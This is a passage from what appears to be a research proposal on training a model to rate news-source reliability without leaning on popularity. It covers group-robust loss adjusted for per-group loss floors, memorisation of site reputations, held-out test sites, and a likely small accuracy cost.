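The group-robust objective would need an adjustment, because some groups are harder than others even for an ideal model. If a model knows only how often a source is right, the lowest average logistic loss it can achieve on that source's claims is about 0.20 for a source that is right 95% of the time and about 0.69 for one that is right 55% of the time. Without a correction, training would concentrate on the unreliable sources, where no improvement is possible. Researchers could instead minimise the gap between each group's loss and the lowest loss it can reach.

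A model could also memorise the right amount of trust for each site in the training set, as networks memorised the exceptions in Waterbirds. The test would therefore have to use different sites, including obscure reliable ones that the model can rate correctly. If the model's trust became more accurate only for the training sites, it would have memorised their reputations and might still rely on fame for other sites.

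If popularity is some evidence of reliability, a model successfully trained to ignore it will judge unfamiliar sites slightly less accurately. Bhadani and colleagues found almost no relationship between audience size and reliability among American news sites, so the loss of accuracy there would probably be small.
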